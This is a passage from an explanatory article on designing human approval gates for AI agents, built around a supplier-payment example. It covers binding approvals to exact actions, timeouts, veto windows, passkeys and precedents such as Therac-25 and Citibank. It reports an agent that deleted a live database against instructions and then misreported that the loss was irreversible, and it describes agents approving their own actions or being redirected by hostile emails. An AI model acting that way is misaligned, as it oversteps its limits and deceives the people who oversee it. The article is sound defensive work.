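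When the page opens, focus should go to the heading. A manager who uses only a keyboard can still reach Approve with Tab, then press it as a separate step. A prompt that appears while someone is typing elsewhere, as often happens in a code editor, should not take focus. One commenter on the 2002 bug proposed this for Firefox, so that keystrokes would keep going to the original window until the user deliberately switched to the dialog.

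In OpenAI's command-line sample, described earlier, pressing Enter alone refuses the request. That is reasonable in a terminal, where the program cannot continue without an answer. On a payment page, Enter should do nothing, because an accidental refusal could leave a genuine supplier unpaid.

Another website can also use clickjacking, which means loading the approval page in an invisible frame over something harmless, so that a visitor who tries to click the harmless thing presses Approve instead. A delay does not reliably stop this, because the frame may have been open for minutes, but the server can send a header instructing browsers not to display the page inside other sites.

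### Data entry on the Therac-25

Typing is harder to do by accident than clicking, but people who have to type the same kind of thing all day will ask for a shortcut. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes what happened when the maker of a radiation machine provided one.

Operators of the Therac-25 set up part of each treatment by hand beside the patient, then typed the prescription and settings at a terminal outside the room. The computer compared the two sets of values and allowed treatment only if they matched. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, says operators complained that the typing took too long. Before installing the first machine, the manufacturer, AECL, changed the software so that pressing carriage return copied a value from the treatment room, and operators could complete the form with a quick series of key presses.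 Because a copied value matches the original even if the original is wrong, the comparison could no longer catch a mistake made in the treatment room unless the operator retyped the value.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return several times to keep the other values, and pressed "B" to turn on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". Because the machine classed the fault as minor, she could resume treatment by pressing "P", and she did. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the accident. In April, a second patient at the same centre received a fatal overdose after the operator made the same correction.

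The return key let operators work faster. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and Leveson and Turner explain that a programming error made it miss a change of mode completed within that time. A practised operator could easily correct the mode faster than that. Checking the screen more carefully would not have helped, because the screen showed the corrected mode.

Leveson and Turner call the interface "really a side issue" in the accidents. They put more weight on AECL's poor software engineering, its failure to follow up reports, and its removal of hardware interlocks, which prevent the beam from firing whatever the software does. The older Therac-20 had the same programming error, but its protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error only blew fuses. An approval screen is limited in the same way, because even the most attentive manager cannot stop the executor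 from sending the money to an account other than the one on the page.

Another defect in the machine is closer to the problem of stray gestures. Leveson and Turner quote a 1987 memo from the US Food and Drug Administration, which says that if an operator typed "B" but used the down or right arrow to go back and edit the prescription before pressing return, the machine read the arrow as return and started the exposure. AECL's final plan disabled all but three editing keys. It also required operators to re-enter every setting after a dose-related interruption, and added a foot switch that they had to hold down while certain parts of the machine moved.

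Retyping the account number is most useful to the finance manager if the number comes from somewhere other than the page. If the manager calls the supplier on the phone number already on file and types the account number the supplier reads out, the server can compare it with the one in the pending payment. The two would not match if the payment were going to a thief's account. A Copy button beside the field would remove this protection, as the return key did on the Therac-25.

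### Presence, identity and approval

In *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask for approval*, Gervais describes an agent about to send a confidential file to an outside adviser. The system matches a biometric sample, such as a face scan, to an employee and labels the transfer "human-approved". Gervais objects that this merges three separate claims, each of which can be true without the next: that a person was present, that they were the right person, and that they agreed to send this file to this recipient.

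W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), or WebAuthn, is the standard behind passkeys, the cryptographic credentials that a phone, computer or hardware key uses to sign a login. As Gervais explains, the standard distinguishes a test of user presence, typically a touch, from user verification, which involves a PIN, password or biometric check. A W3C draft (2025) described a successful login as proving "the presence and consent of the user". A payment system should not treat this consent to log in as consent to pay.

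The US standards agency NIST uses the term "authentication intent" in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) when a person has to respond explicitly to each login request. This is meant to make it harder for malware to use a credential without its owner's knowledge. A phone's front camera may capture a face while the owner is doing something else, so NIST requires a further act in that case, such as tapping a button. Gervais notes that even then, the person has shown only an intention to log in.

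The acts available to a designer compare as follows.

| Act | Effort | Likely mistake | What it shows when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking Approve | One click | A stray or double click | Someone or something using the session clicked |
| Typing a fixed phrase, such as "approve" | A few seconds | Typing it from habit | The click was probably not a slip |
| Typing the account number | Longer, especially with a phone call | A typing error, which the server can catch | Whoever typed it had this payment's details |
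| Deciding on a second page | One more page and click | Clicking through both pages | Someone or something took two steps |
| Touching a hardware key | The key must be at hand | Touching it for a different request | A person was probably present |
| Using a passkey with a PIN or fingerprint | A few seconds | Unlocking it for a different request | Probably the right person |
| Live face check | A few seconds and a camera | Completing the scan before reading | Probably the right person, if nobody has fooled the check |

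The first four acts give more evidence about the action, and the last three give more about the person. A valuable payment needs one of each kind. Typing the account number and then using a passkey would give the company evidence that the finance manager took part and dealt with this payment. It would not show that the manager understood the request or acted freely, and Gervais thinks no approval process can prove either.

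Asking the manager to compare two codes is a weaker check than asking them to type one. According to Gervais, NIST no longer accepts login prompts that ask people to check that two codes match and then approve, because people may approve without comparing them. If they have to type the code, the server can check it.

### Keeping the act out of the agent's reach

An agent that controls the manager's browser can wait out a one-second delay, open the second page and type the digits shown there. If the server accepts these steps as proof of the manager's approval, the agent can approve its own payment. HARP, a draft protocol for approving agents' actions, criticises coding tools in which the programmer clicks Approve inside the editor that the agent controls. HARP's *Spec Overview* moves approval to a separate device under the person's control.

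Other designs keep the agent out of the exchange between the server and the person. In *AAuth* (2026), a draft standard, the authorisation server can ask the user directly for approval while the agent keeps checking for an answer. IBM describes a similar arrangement with the login company Auth0 and Yubico, which makes hardware keys. For high-risk actions, the system sends the responsible person a request describing the action through a separate channel.

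A hardware key requires a physical touch, which software cannot perform, but software can choose when to ask for it. Suppose the agent opens the approval page just as the manager is about to log in to email with the same key. The manager touches the key, expecting to log in, and approves the payment. This is the same attack as the timed click of 2002, using a key instead of a mouse. Many keys have no screen, so the manager relies on the computer to show what the touch is for, and in this case the agent controls what the computer shows. A phone that the agent cannot access can display the payment and let the manager approve or reject it there.

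None of this helps if the reviewer has given the agent the means to approve. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo of NIST told a 2026 conference that the problems the agency had seen included people sharing too many of their credentials with their agents. The accounts department should use a credential for approvals that the manager uses for nothing else, and should not store it in a password manager that the agent can open.

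### The Human Approval and Presence Specification

iProov, which sells biometric identity checks, published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) on September 17, 2026. It addresses agents that stay within their permissions but do something nobody intended, for instance because a hostile email has redirected them. For actions that an organisation considers sensitive, the system pauses the agent and shows a person the exact action it proposes. The system then obtains proof that a person is present and approves, and checks that proof against the action before letting the agent continue.

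iProov calls the HAPS specification experimental, and its sample code covers only part of it. HAPS does not prescribe how to prove that a person is present. iProov's own product uses a liveness check, which tries to establish that a face belongs to a living person in front of the camera. Chief executive Andrew Bud argues in Biometric Update's *iProov brings liveness proof to AI agent authorization with HAPS implementation* that this protects against impersonation because agents "will never have faces".

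That argument is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker needs only a convincing video of a face. Gervais warns that someone could replay an old sample or feed a false one into the system, and a liveness check has to detect both. In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a product manager at Yubico writes that criminals increasingly use deepfakes to pass face checks on phones, and recommends hardware keys. Each company favours the method it sells. A key is harder to imitate remotely, but a colleague can borrow it, so the key should also require a PIN or fingerprint for the supplier's payment.

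Hardware keys, typically used to log in, are also starting to be used to approve single actions. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows* reports that Yubico's new firmware can produce a signature for each action, relying partly on a WebAuthn extension that is still a developer preview. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes two products that already collect approvals. Hypr's product sends the request to a human supervisor, who approves it with a passkey, while a gateway keeps the credentials for the company's tools away from the agent. In Proof's product, the agent presents the action to the user, and a protected key signs the terms the user approves. This is safe only if the user sees the terms the key will sign, not just the agent's description of them.

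### Reading on one page and deciding on another

For the $48,000 payment, the accounts department could divide the work like this:

1. The reading page shows the email, the invoice and both account numbers in a read-only session. It has no Approve button, only a link to the decision page, and following the link changes nothing.
2. The manager opens the decision page on a phone that the agent cannot use. After a separate login, the page shows the amount, the supplier and the two account numbers as plain text, with none of the supplier's documents.
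3. Refuse works immediately. Approve stays inactive for one second, does not have focus when the page opens, and is not where the manager's finger or cursor has just been.
4. To approve, the manager types the account number the supplier gave by phone, presses Approve and confirms with a passkey.

Separating review from approval prevents a script hidden in the invoice from reaching the page that can authorise the payment, and prevents anyone from approving the payment while scrolling through the documents. For a $20 refund to a known customer, a single page with an ordinary button is enough. Reviewers who face elaborate steps for trivial requests also tend to complete those steps out of habit.

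Refusing should never take more effort than approving. If Approve is a large green button and Refuse is a small link that leads to a compulsory explanation, a busy manager has a reason to approve doubtful payments. The buttons should be the same size and equally easy to find, and any explanation should be optional. Refusing does not need the passkey, because if a manager refuses a genuine payment by mistake, the agent can propose it again. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky recommends also letting the reviewer ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority. Otherwise, a manager who is unsure must either refuse an invoice that may be genuine or approve one that may be fraudulent.

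The company also has to decide what happens when the manager loses the phone or the passkey. If the system accepts a password and a click instead, an attacker can avoid the passkey check by claiming the passkey is lost. Gervais argues that any alternative needs controls appropriate to the action being approved. For this payment, a second approver could use their own passkey, even if the supplier has to wait a day for the money.

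## Tying the approval to the exact action that was shown

If the company sends its payments to the bank in one batch each night, the executor might not send the payment until hours after the finance manager approves it on the phone. In the meantime, the agent might read another email and update the account number, or a colleague might correct the amount. If the system records only that payment 1187 was approved, the executor will send whatever payment 1187 contains by then.

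Tsipursky imagines an employee who uses a face scan to approve an agent's order for machinery. Two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the shipping address. The scan was genuine, but the employee approved only the original order. Binding prevents this by tying an approval to the exact action the person saw, so that the approval stops working if the action changes.

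Agents have made it more necessary to tie an approval to the exact action shown. In *Guarded Commits* (2026), Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues point out that a person who approved a code change on GitHub could typically merge it with the same login. With an agent, the person reads the change in one place, while the agent may hold the merging credential in another. A log entry reading "Alice approved" does not show the merging software which version she saw.

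### From the proposal to the receipt

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture for students who build agent systems, sets out a sequence that suits the accounts department. When the agent proposes the payment, the server records the whole action. The record must contain the supplier's account number itself, rather than an instruction to "pay the supplier's current account", because the account on file can change after the approval. It must also contain the amount, currency, invoice number, payment date and the account the money will come from.

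A program then puts the record into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and each value written in one way. Otherwise "48000" and "48,000.00" would look like different payments. It uses this text to compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters however long the record is. It is designed to make it infeasible to construct two records with the same hash. The standard form should remove only differences that cannot matter. If it dropped letters from account numbers, two accounts that differed by one letter would have the same hash.

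The review page, like the preview, should take its text from this record. Otherwise, the hash could match even though the manager had approved something else. The browser should send the hash back with the decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues also store the evidence shown to the reviewer and the version of the software that displayed it, so that an investigator can reconstruct the page. The investigator cannot recover anything the reviewer saw elsewhere, such as an email in the manager's own mailbox.

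The server stores the approval with the payment's hash, the approver's identity, the time, an expiry time and a random number that works only once. The random number is necessary because identical actions have the same hash. Without it, the manager's approval of an email to a customer could be reused to send an identical email tomorrow.

Just before paying, the executor computes the hash again from the payment it is about to send and compares it with the earlier one. It also rechecks the facts the decision relied on. In the lecture's example, a person approves publishing a quiz assuming that no student has attempted it yet. For the supplier's payment, the executor would check that the invoice is still unpaid, that the supplier is not blocked and that nobody has withdrawn the approval. If any check fails, the executor stops and the system prepares a new request.

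Using an approval only once is difficult because the connection to the bank might fail before the bank's answer arrives. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the executor retry with a key derived from the approval record. If the bank supports such keys, it can recognise the retry as a repeat and pay only once.

Finally, the executor writes a receipt with the approval's number, the bank's reference, the amount and the account that received the money, so that someone can compare the result with what the manager approved. The agent's own account of what it did is not a substitute for this receipt. The lecture gives the example of an agent on the coding platform Replit that erased a live database in July 2025, although its user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. The agent then reported that the deletion could not be reversed, but restoring the data worked.

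### One changed digit

Suppose the supplier really has changed banks. The manager phones the supplier, hears an account number ending in 7306, and approves the $48,000 payment to it. That afternoon the agent rereads a blurred invoice and changes the ending to 7806. The new record has a different hash, so the executor does not pay, whether the change was a misreading or a fraud. The manager gets a new request with the two numbers side by side.

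Other changes call for other checks, as the table shows.

| What happens after the approval | Does the hash match? | What the executor does |
|---|---|---|
| One digit of the account number changes | No | Stops |
| A program rewrites the amount as "48,000.00" | Yes, in the standard form | Pays |
| A colleague pays the same invoice by hand | Yes | Stops, because the invoice is no longer unpaid |
| The bank's answer is lost | Yes | Retries with the same key |
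| A program presents the approval again the next day | Yes | Stops, because the single-use number has gone |

The manager may also want to change the payment, for example by holding back $8,000 for missing goods. Bindschaedler and colleagues handle edits by storing separate hashes of the original, the edit and the result. The executor accepts only the result, so the manager's approval of $40,000 cannot release $48,000.

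These checks fail if the agent can reach the bank by another route, so Bindschaedler and colleagues, like Vuppala, give the credential only to the executor. They note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could skip the check. As evidence for the design, they reconstructed approval records for 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. This showed that the records can be built from real work, but they did not compare the design with an approval system in use.

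### Stale approvals on GitHub

GitHub already ties approvals to content. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the site records the state of the diff (the set of changes the reviewer saw) when a reviewer approves a pull request. If the project has turned on the relevant setting, GitHub dismisses the approval as stale when the diff changes, and someone has to approve the work again before it can be merged. By default, administrators can bypass this rule.

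GitHub had to close several gaps in how it tied approvals to the code being merged. Until 2023, people could create the merged version on their own computer, add unreviewed changes and upload it. The approved pull request stayed the same, but different code went into the project. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that such a merge must now exactly match the one GitHub generates. An approval also becomes stale if there is a change in the merge base, which is the version from which the two lines of work last diverged. GitHub also stopped combining approvals from separate pull requests that contained the same work, which had let people merge a pull request that nobody had approved.

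Fresh approvals take time when many people have to review the same work. GitHub offers a compromise in which old approvals stand as long as someone other than the author of the latest changes approves those changes. It considers dismissing old approvals safer if a project's maintainers worry about people adding unapproved content to approved work. A payment has few reviewers and few fields, so the accounts department has little reason to accept the compromise.

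GitHub also separates reading from approving. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* explains that a reviewer can mark a file as "Viewed", which collapses it and moves a progress bar. The reviewer chooses separately whether to approve when submitting the review. If a file changes later, GitHub removes the mark and shows a "Changed since last view" badge, according to *Mark files as viewed*. The payment page could offer the same mark for the invoice and the email. The manager would have to set the mark deliberately, so opening a file would still record no progress, and the mark would never count as approval.

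### Terraform's saved plan

A saved Terraform plan works much like a stored payment, except that code may run while Terraform creates the plan. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform performs the operations in the saved file and accepts no further planning options. Terraform also performs them without a confirmation prompt, because passing it the file counts as approval. A company that wants a person to decide must therefore control who, or what, can run `terraform apply`.

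Terraform refuses to apply a saved plan if its own record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made. Each version of that record has a serial number, which Terraform copies into the plan file. When someone applies the plan, Terraform compares that number with the latest one and reports "Saved plan is stale" if they differ. This comparison would miss a change made by hand in the cloud provider's control panel, because such a change does not create a new version of the record. The executor for the supplier's payment should therefore check the actual invoice and account as well as version numbers.

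The check can also be too strict. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a user reported that Terraform had refused a plan although the record's content had not changed. The user suspected a new timestamp, but a reply explained that Terraform goes by the serial number. A needless refusal means producing and reviewing another plan, which is better than applying a plan to servers that have changed since someone read it.

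### Payment codes in Europe

For many electronic payments, European law requires the code a bank accepts from the payer to be tied to that payment, which is called dynamic linking. The rule applies when the bank has to use strong customer authentication, which confirms the payer's identity with at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. Under Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. Banks must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. The law doesn't require a particular technology, so one-time passwords and digital signatures can both qualify (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018).

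Some code-generating devices accept only digits, but European account numbers can contain letters. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows a code to include only a meaningful part of the account number, or none of it, if a change of payee still invalidates the code. A bank whose code covered only the last four digits would need another way to catch a change earlier in the number. A company that writes its own executor can avoid the problem by hashing the whole record.

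For a batch, the code has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. As worded, this requirement could allow amounts to be moved between payees without detection. If the manager approved $48,000 for one supplier and $2,000 for another, swapping the two amounts would leave the total at $50,000 and the payees unchanged. The accounts department should include every line of a batch in the hash.

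The rule is still in force, and the planned Payment Services Regulation would keep it. The Council of the EU's text (2026) requires authentication that links a remote payment to a specific amount and payee. Parliament has yet to adopt the regulation. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the final vote is due around December 14, 2026, and that most provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

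The three designs bind different things:

| Design | What the approval covers | What cancels it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, with stale approvals dismissed | The changes in one pull request | A change to the diff or merge base | Changes in the evidence the reviewer relied on |
| Terraform's saved plan | The operations in the file | A new version of Terraform's record | Changes made outside Terraform |
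| Dynamic linking | The amount and the payee | A change to either | An invoice that somebody has already paid |

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

A system can do exactly what people approved and still produce a result none of them intended. On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also sent them almost $900 million of its own money, as the federal court in New York found in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

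Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to make the interest payments. According to *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, an account by the law firm Cadwalader, the easiest method was to enter the loan as fully paid off, which triggered those payments. Staff were supposed to direct the principal, the amount borrowed, to an internal account, because Flexcube sent payments out of the bank unless someone overrode the default.

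To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to tick three boxes and enter the internal account number in the relevant fields. Under its "six-eye" procedure, one employee entered the payment, a second checked it and a third approved it. All three wrongly believed that setting the "PRINCIPAL" field was enough, according to the court's findings quoted in JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed*. The screen encouraged the mistake. Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* reproduces the screen and notes that the user had clearly directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account.

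In February 2021, the court ruled that the lenders could keep the roughly $500 million they had not returned. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, and Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

Citibank's approval screen needed a line such as "Money leaving the bank: $900 million". A program could have calculated that figure from the settings, and anyone expecting $7.8 million would have seen the difference. Hashing the settings would not have helped, because nobody changed them after the approval. More reviewers might not have helped either, since the three who looked all misunderstood one field in the same way.

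The approval can cover this figure too. If the manager approves a record that includes "Total leaving the company: $48,000", the executor can add up the outgoing transfers before sending them and stop if the total is higher. The same check would have blocked Citibank's transfer if the approved record had included a limit of $7.8 million and the program had calculated the total from the transfers themselves, not from the staff's reading of the screen.

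### One action, one session or all actions of a kind

Binding every approval to one exact action means asking every time, so many products let people approve more than one action at once. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), design guidance from AWS, describes three options: "Allow this time", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". The last two also apply to later uses of the same tool or command. That may be reasonable for a tool that lists pull requests, but permission for a "send payment" tool would cover any amount to any account. For single consequential actions, the guidance recommends one decision with no choice of scope. It adds a typed confirmation when an irreversible action affects a single item.

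Tsipursky argues that approval for one payment should not carry over to a later one just because both happen during the same login session. The session may have begun before the fraudulent email arrived, and the executor cannot determine from the login which payments the manager has considered.

The accounts department can still give standing approval for small, similar actions if it states the limits. It might allow refunds of up to $20 to existing customers, at most 50 a day, until the end of the month. The executor checks every refund against those limits, so it can pay out at most $1,000 a day. Bindschaedler and colleagues require similar rules to specify which cases they cover, which checks run, which faults those checks would miss and how to reverse a mistake. In the translation data they studied, they used the records to trace extra disagreement with past human decisions to a single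 rule for skipping review.

They also let a system reuse an earlier decision if the new case matches it exactly in the standard form, the policy is unchanged and the earlier reviewer's credentials are still sufficient. Each reuse gets its own record pointing back to the original decision, so that nobody reading the log thinks a person reviewed the case again. Reuse would rarely save the finance manager any work, because two invoices seldom match exactly, but requiring an exact match also prevents an approval for one supplier from being reused for another.

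If an approval expires, there is less time for something the executor does not check to go wrong. The Austin lecture's sample approval lasts 15 minutes, and Tsipursky gives five minutes as an example for a narrowly defined action. Both are too short for a payment approved at noon and sent at midnight. The department could ask for the decision shortly before the batch goes out, or let the approval last until midnight and rely on the final recheck. Unanswered requests need a separate time limit.

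### What agent frameworks do with a decision

Agent products differ in how closely they tie an approval to a specific action. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the permission prompts in Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Workspace stop a tool call before it runs but leave no approval record for an executor to check. CopilotKit's *Governed Action Approval UI*, a guide to a toolkit for building agent interfaces, describes a closer tie. Its sample email tool hashes the recipient, subject and body in a fixed order to make the action's identifier. After the person answers, the tool sends the email only if the identifier in the approval matches the action's.

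The sample has no expiry time or single-use number, and it keeps only the first 16 characters of the hash. A payment system should keep the whole hash, because a shorter one makes it easier to find two actions that share it. As in OpenAI's short sample, displaying an action can approve it. If a policy has already marked the action as allowed, the approval card sends the approval as soon as it appears. The server should release such actions itself. CopilotKit does advise developers to check the policy on the server before showing the request.

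Even when an approval is tied to the exact action, the software between the reviewer and the executor can still fail to carry it out. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (November 2026), Deng, Lu and colleagues tested whether approved work finished and rejected work stopped. They gave three models 100 shop tasks each, such as cancelling orders, and ran every task once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions but left seven of the 300 approved tasks unfinished. In one case, the model cancelled one order, then asked again about another cancellation the user had already approved. Asking again was reasonable in another case, where the model had found a price difference that the user had not been told about.

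The frameworks that run the models lost more approvals. When a user approved two cancellations in one reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of them, in all three tasks and with all three models. It carried out both when the user approved them in separate replies. CrewAI, another framework, recorded approvals but did not always reschedule the approved step after a pause, so 336 of 672 approved actions never ran. After a repair to its scheduling code, all 672 ran. Deng and colleagues chose tests likely to expose faults, so these numbers do not measure how often approvals get lost in ordinary use.

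A lost approval can lead the company to pay an invoice twice. If the supplier complains about not being paid and the manager approves a second request, the first may still run later. Checking that the invoice is unpaid before each payment prevents this.

The study also found that approvals could remain in force after their conditions no longer held. With the framework Agno, a user approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then reduced the balance, and the transfer still ran in all four trials. The amount and payee had not changed, so a hash of those details would have matched. To catch the problem, the executor needed to check the balance again before making the transfer. Other researchers have found agent products in which the action that ran did not match the one a person had approved.

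The executor should pay only if the stored decision is an approval of that payment. It should never treat the arrival of an answer as permission, because the answer may be a rejection. Deng and colleagues compared what happened after Approve and Reject in 59 publicly shared n8n workflows, and found that four carried out the action after a rejection. Three never tested which answer the person had given, and one of these went on to publish a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path correctly but then wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four would pass a check that only looks for an approval step.

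## Handling silence, time limits and the record of who looked

The finance manager opens the $48,000 payment request at 10:14 and closes it a minute later without pressing Approve or Refuse. The manager may be waiting for the supplier to call back, may distrust the new account number, or may have gone into a meeting and forgotten the request. The server receives the same information in each case, so the visit doesn't show what the manager thinks of the payment.

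Besides a rule about looking, the accounts department needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds, because the invoice has a due date and the agent may be waiting for an answer. A company could change the evening-release rule described earlier to ignore views and send every payment that nobody has refused by the evening. The new version passes the replay test, since deleting the views from the payment's history doesn't change the outcome, but it would still pay a thief while the manager waited for a phone call.

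### Approval and veto

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts without regard to the person. The middle levels differ mainly in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | The payment if the manager does nothing |
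|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests an action | Nobody makes it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It stays on hold |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The money leaves when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | The money has already left |

The payment page described so far works at level 5. Level 6 is a veto window, in which the action runs unless someone objects. Both levels can use the same documents and buttons, so a reviewer may not know which level applies. The page should make the level clear beside the deadline, for example with "If nobody decides by 18:00, this payment will not be sent."

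The scale describes systems and was never meant to tell designers which level to choose, but campaigners against autonomous weapons have used similar levels to argue for limits. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* rejects a short veto window for attacks because it leaves operators no time for doubt and reinforces automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it.

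The committee also rejects systems in which the computer picks a target and a person only approves it. It cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators using this kind of control were significantly less accurate. So although Level 5 stops a payment from going out just because the finance manager was at lunch, it doesn't ensure that the manager will judge the payment well.

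### When a veto window is defensible

Suppose a security agent detects that a laptop is encrypting shared files and proposes cutting it off from the network. If the agent waits an hour for an answer, the laptop may encrypt the rest. A mistaken disconnection would leave someone without the use of a laptop until the IT department reconnects it. Since delay is likely to do more harm than a disconnection the company can reverse, it makes sense to let the agent proceed after two minutes unless someone objects. The case would be weaker for a server that other machines depend on.

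By the same reasoning, the accounts agent could put a suspicious payment on hold without approval, even though it needs approval to release one. A mistaken hold delays a genuine payment, while a mistaken release could cost the company $48,000.

Veto windows also suit some decisions that are not urgent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's law on AI, certain detailed European Commission rules take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Both bodies receive formal notice and have staff to read the rules, and either can extend the period by another three months. They can also revoke the Commission's power to make such rules, though rules already in force stay valid. A finance manager who receives an email at four o'clock about a payment due to go out at six has none of these protections.

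The accounts department could offer the extension through a "Need more time" button. This doesn't break the rule that viewing a request must not change its deadline, because the manager asks for the extra time deliberately. The system should limit the number of extensions so that a payment cannot stay pending for months.

If an action runs because nobody objected during a veto window, its authority comes from whoever set up the window, not from the people who stayed silent. The log should therefore name the person who adopted the rule and read "Refund sent under the small-refunds rule; no objection by 18:00" rather than "Approved by finance manager", which would be false.

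### The price of counting silence as yes

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests a year and reviewers leave 1,000 of them unanswered, 20 of which are harmful. Treating silence as approval lets those 20 harmful actions run, while treating it as refusal stops them but delays the 980 harmless ones.

If 20 of 1,000 unanswered requests are harmful, counting silence as yes costs 20H and counting it as no costs 980D, where H is the average loss from a harmful action and D is the average cost of delaying a harmless one. Yes is therefore cheaper only if H is less than 49 times D. If a late payment costs the company $50 in fees and staff time, the break-even loss is $2,450, far below the $48,000 at stake in the supplier's payment. For any share p of unanswered requests that is harmful, the break-even ratio of H to D is (1 − p)/p, which falls from 49 to 9 if p rises from 2% to 10%.

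The share may well be higher among unanswered requests than others, because people tend to put off decisions they are unsure about. It can also rise once criminals learn that the company pays when nobody answers, because they can then send a false invoice just before a public holiday.

If silence counts as no, the company can block fewer harmless actions by passing unanswered requests to a second reviewer. If that person answers 90% of them, and the rest contain the same share of harmful requests as before, 98 harmless actions and two harmful ones remain undecided. If the second reviewer approves the other 882 harmless actions, they are delayed only by the time it took to reach that reviewer.

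### What agent products do when time runs out

AWS warns in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* that agents can stall indefinitely if an approval process has no time limit. It advises developers to pass an unanswered request to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. It also recommends sorting actions by risk, so that low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run with the operator's knowledge, and high-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval.

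*Approvals & HITL*, the manual for an agent platform from the German IT company T-Systems, describes a similar process. The platform alerts backup approvers as the deadline approaches. When the deadline passes, it either rejects the request, which the manual calls the "safe default", or sends it to a more senior group.

Some coding agents have treated silence as permission to continue. Google's Jules shows the programmer a plan before it writes any code. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, if the programmer navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan, so there is "no need to babysit". The timer will therefore approve a plan even if the programmer disliked it and closed the page to think. The harm is usually small because the programmer can discard the code, but the same timer on a payment page would send the money.

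Anthropic's Claude Code asks users multiple-choice questions as it works. nocode.tech reports that in version 2.1.198, if a question went unanswered for 60 seconds, the model received a message to "Proceed using your best judgment". A countdown appeared only for the last 20 seconds, so until then the question seemed to have no time limit. If a user answered part of a longer question and stepped away, the program submitted the incomplete answers.

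Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the change, apologised in an online discussion and explained that questions had been blocking long jobs. Another participant had left the agent to work for hours and returned to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question. Thariq had not intended the questions as a safety gate but acknowledged that some users had come to treat them as one, and said the timeout should have been optional from the start. Anthropic has since turned it off by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, both questions and tool permission requests in the company's developer toolkit pause the agent until the application responds.

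Users can still turn the timeout on. The program then takes whichever option is selected when the time runs out, according to *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, an article from the Japanese IT company Classmethod. Classmethod recommends a long limit for unattended work and no limit if important decisions are likely.

In Cursor, "no" can also be the riskier default when a user doesn't respond. The agent needs the user's approval to switch into *Plan* mode, where it works out what to do before changing anything. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, these approvals expire after 15 seconds. If one expires while the user is working in another window, Cursor tells the agent that the user rejected the switch. The agent can then proceed without planning, even if the user explicitly asked it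 to plan first. A safe default has to be the outcome that changes least, whether that is approval or rejection.

A timeout can also interrupt somebody who is answering. In another thread on the forum, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user found that a question timed out whether they left it untouched, typed part of an answer, or selected an answer without pressing Continue. Claude Code submitted unfinished answers and Cursor ignored them, and either response can misrepresent what the user wanted. A payment page should save the unfinished entry, warn the manager before the deadline and offer more time.

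When the request to pay the supplier expires, the system should record that nobody decided, whether or not anyone opened it, and tell the agent the same thing. The agent can then propose the payment again as a new request.

### Silence and scrolling in European consent law

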